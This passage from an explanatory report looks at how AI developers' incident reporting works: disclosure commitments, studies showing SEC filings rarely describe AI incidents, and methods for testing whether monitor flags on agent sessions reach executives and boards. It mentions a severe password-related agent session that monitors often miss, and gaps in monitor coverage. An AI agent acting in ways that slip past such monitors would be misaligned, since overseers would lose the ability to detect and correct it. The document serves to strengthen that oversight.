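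Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These commitments are voluntary, and as of December 4 Congress had passed none of its three major proposals on frontier AI, according to the publication Transformer. If the companies keep to this schedule, their auditors may start before the standards exist and have to decide for themselves at first what a sound reporting system looks like.

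### What reaches investors

US public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar rule for AI incidents, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not adopted one. Two studies have measured how often companies mention AI incidents in their filings without such a rule.

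Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 AI incidents from a public database compiled from media reports to 21 companies listed in the US. They then searched each company's filings for the 12 months after each incident. Companies described only four of the incidents specifically. For three others, they mentioned a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without detailing the event behind it. For 278, the filings contained only general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 the researchers found nothing related.

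Companies were not detectably more likely to tell investors about severe incidents than about limited ones. They disclosed two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones, counting the legal consequences, but with only seven disclosures in total, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The disclosed incidents tended to have affected the company's accounts or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its driverless-car business.

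To check their search, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents it had classed as undisclosed and found no missed disclosures. By the formula behind the rule of three, up to 7.2% of the incidents classed as undisclosed could still have been disclosed, at 95% confidence.

A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. It used AI models to classify 1,901 incidents and the risks in company filings. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed even the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next filing. That share falls to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure. Filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes.

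Securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, and directors receive other reports, so neither study shows that companies broke the law or hid anything from their boards. But most readers of a filing learn that a kind of harm is possible, not that it has happened. The first study excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies, but some AI developers may soon have to file too. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October. That month the SEC's enforcement chief said the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

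### Rerunning past incidents

A company can test its reporting system by running the records of past severe incidents through it, from the monitor to the monthly page. Staff then note the step at which each incident disappears. They can also use other companies' incidents if the published accounts are detailed enough to reconstruct them.

In the invented company, the password session would now get through the later steps, because a reviewer reads every flag and an S4 rating triggers escalation. But a session like this one would still have only a 48% chance of being flagged, partly because the monitor never reads 40% of sessions. Staff who tested the monitor by feeding it the transcript directly would miss that gap.

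OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this test on their monitors, although OpenAI had already used the Hugging Face incident to improve its monitor. Neither company appears to have published a test of whether an event reaches the page its executives read.

Staff can avoid OpenAI's problem by setting some incidents aside to test the system and never using them to improve it. They will have few incidents to set aside, so even a perfect result will leave a wide margin of error. If ten out of ten reach the page, the system could still be losing up to 26% of similar incidents, at 95% confidence.

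### Planting a test event

Rerunning old records does not show whether people will pass a message on at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. To find out, staff can plant a harmless event that looks severe and time its journey to the top. A coordinator keeps the label that identifies it as a test. Everyone else treats it as real until it reaches the chief executive and the chair of the board's safety committee or the time runs out. The result might look like this:

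| Step | Limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the session | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Reviewer rates it S4 | 1 hour after the flag | 50 minutes |
| Responder decides whether to stop the agents | 30 minutes after the rating | 20 minutes |
| Chief risk officer hears | 4 hours after the rating | 3 hours |
| Chief executive and committee chair hear | 24 hours after the rating | Never |

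A test of the monitor alone would have counted this as a success. The chief risk officer may have thought the matter was closed because the responder had already stopped the agents. That mistake is easy to correct once someone knows about it.

Planted events can do some harm. A responder may stop real work, so the company should choose agents it can do without for a day. Staff may also start to dismiss real events as tests, so the company should run these tests only a few times a year and expect staff to respond to tests and real events in the same way. The company must also keep test events out of its incident counts.

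NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills and simulations. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) describes a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. CISA has held an exercise on AI security incidents with more than 50 experts from government and industry, according to SecurityWeek. Such exercises let people practise their decisions, but they do not test whether news of a real event would reach those people. Measuring how long an unannounced test event takes to reach an AI developer's chief executive seems to be only a proposal so far.

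### Asking readers what they would decide

A report of an event can arrive on time and still have no effect if the reader does not understand it. To test understanding, staff can give directors an old monthly page and ask what the worst event was, how much of the exposure was unmonitored and what they would do. Staff can then compare the directors' answers with those of people who have read the full records.

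Directors should also see a page from a quiet month. If they would stop the agents after reading either page, the format may be alarming them regardless of the content. If they would do nothing after reading either one, they may have overlooked the severe event, or they may understand the risk and accept it. The factual questions help to show which. Staff should decide beforehand what counts as failure, for example if more than two of ten directors cannot name the worst event. This test also seems to be only a proposal so far.

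### Signs of trouble

Between tests, readers can look for warning signs in the reports themselves. Each of these can also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator has always been green | The threshold is too loose or the monitor does not work | The event is rare |
| Staff moved a threshold soon after a breach | They have come to accept the danger | Chance alone often pushed the indicator over the old threshold |
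| A count or rate has no exposure or coverage figure beside it | Monitoring has shrunk | Someone cut the figure to save space |
| There are many S3 events but never an S4 | Reviewers avoid the rating that would delay a launch | Safeguards stop events from getting worse |
| The log of decisions not to escalate is empty | Nobody records them | There were no doubtful cases |
| Outsiders find severe events first | The monitors do not cover the right systems | Victims can see damage that the developer cannot |

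The last sign appeared in July, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity. A board could ask each quarter how many known S4 events outsiders noticed before the company did.

A long run of green is hard to interpret. An indicator that should turn amber by chance in 5% of months still has a 29% chance of staying green for two years. Directors would have to wait about five years before an unbroken run of green became good evidence that the indicator was faulty. Staff could instead plant a few test events and find out within days whether the indicator responds to them.
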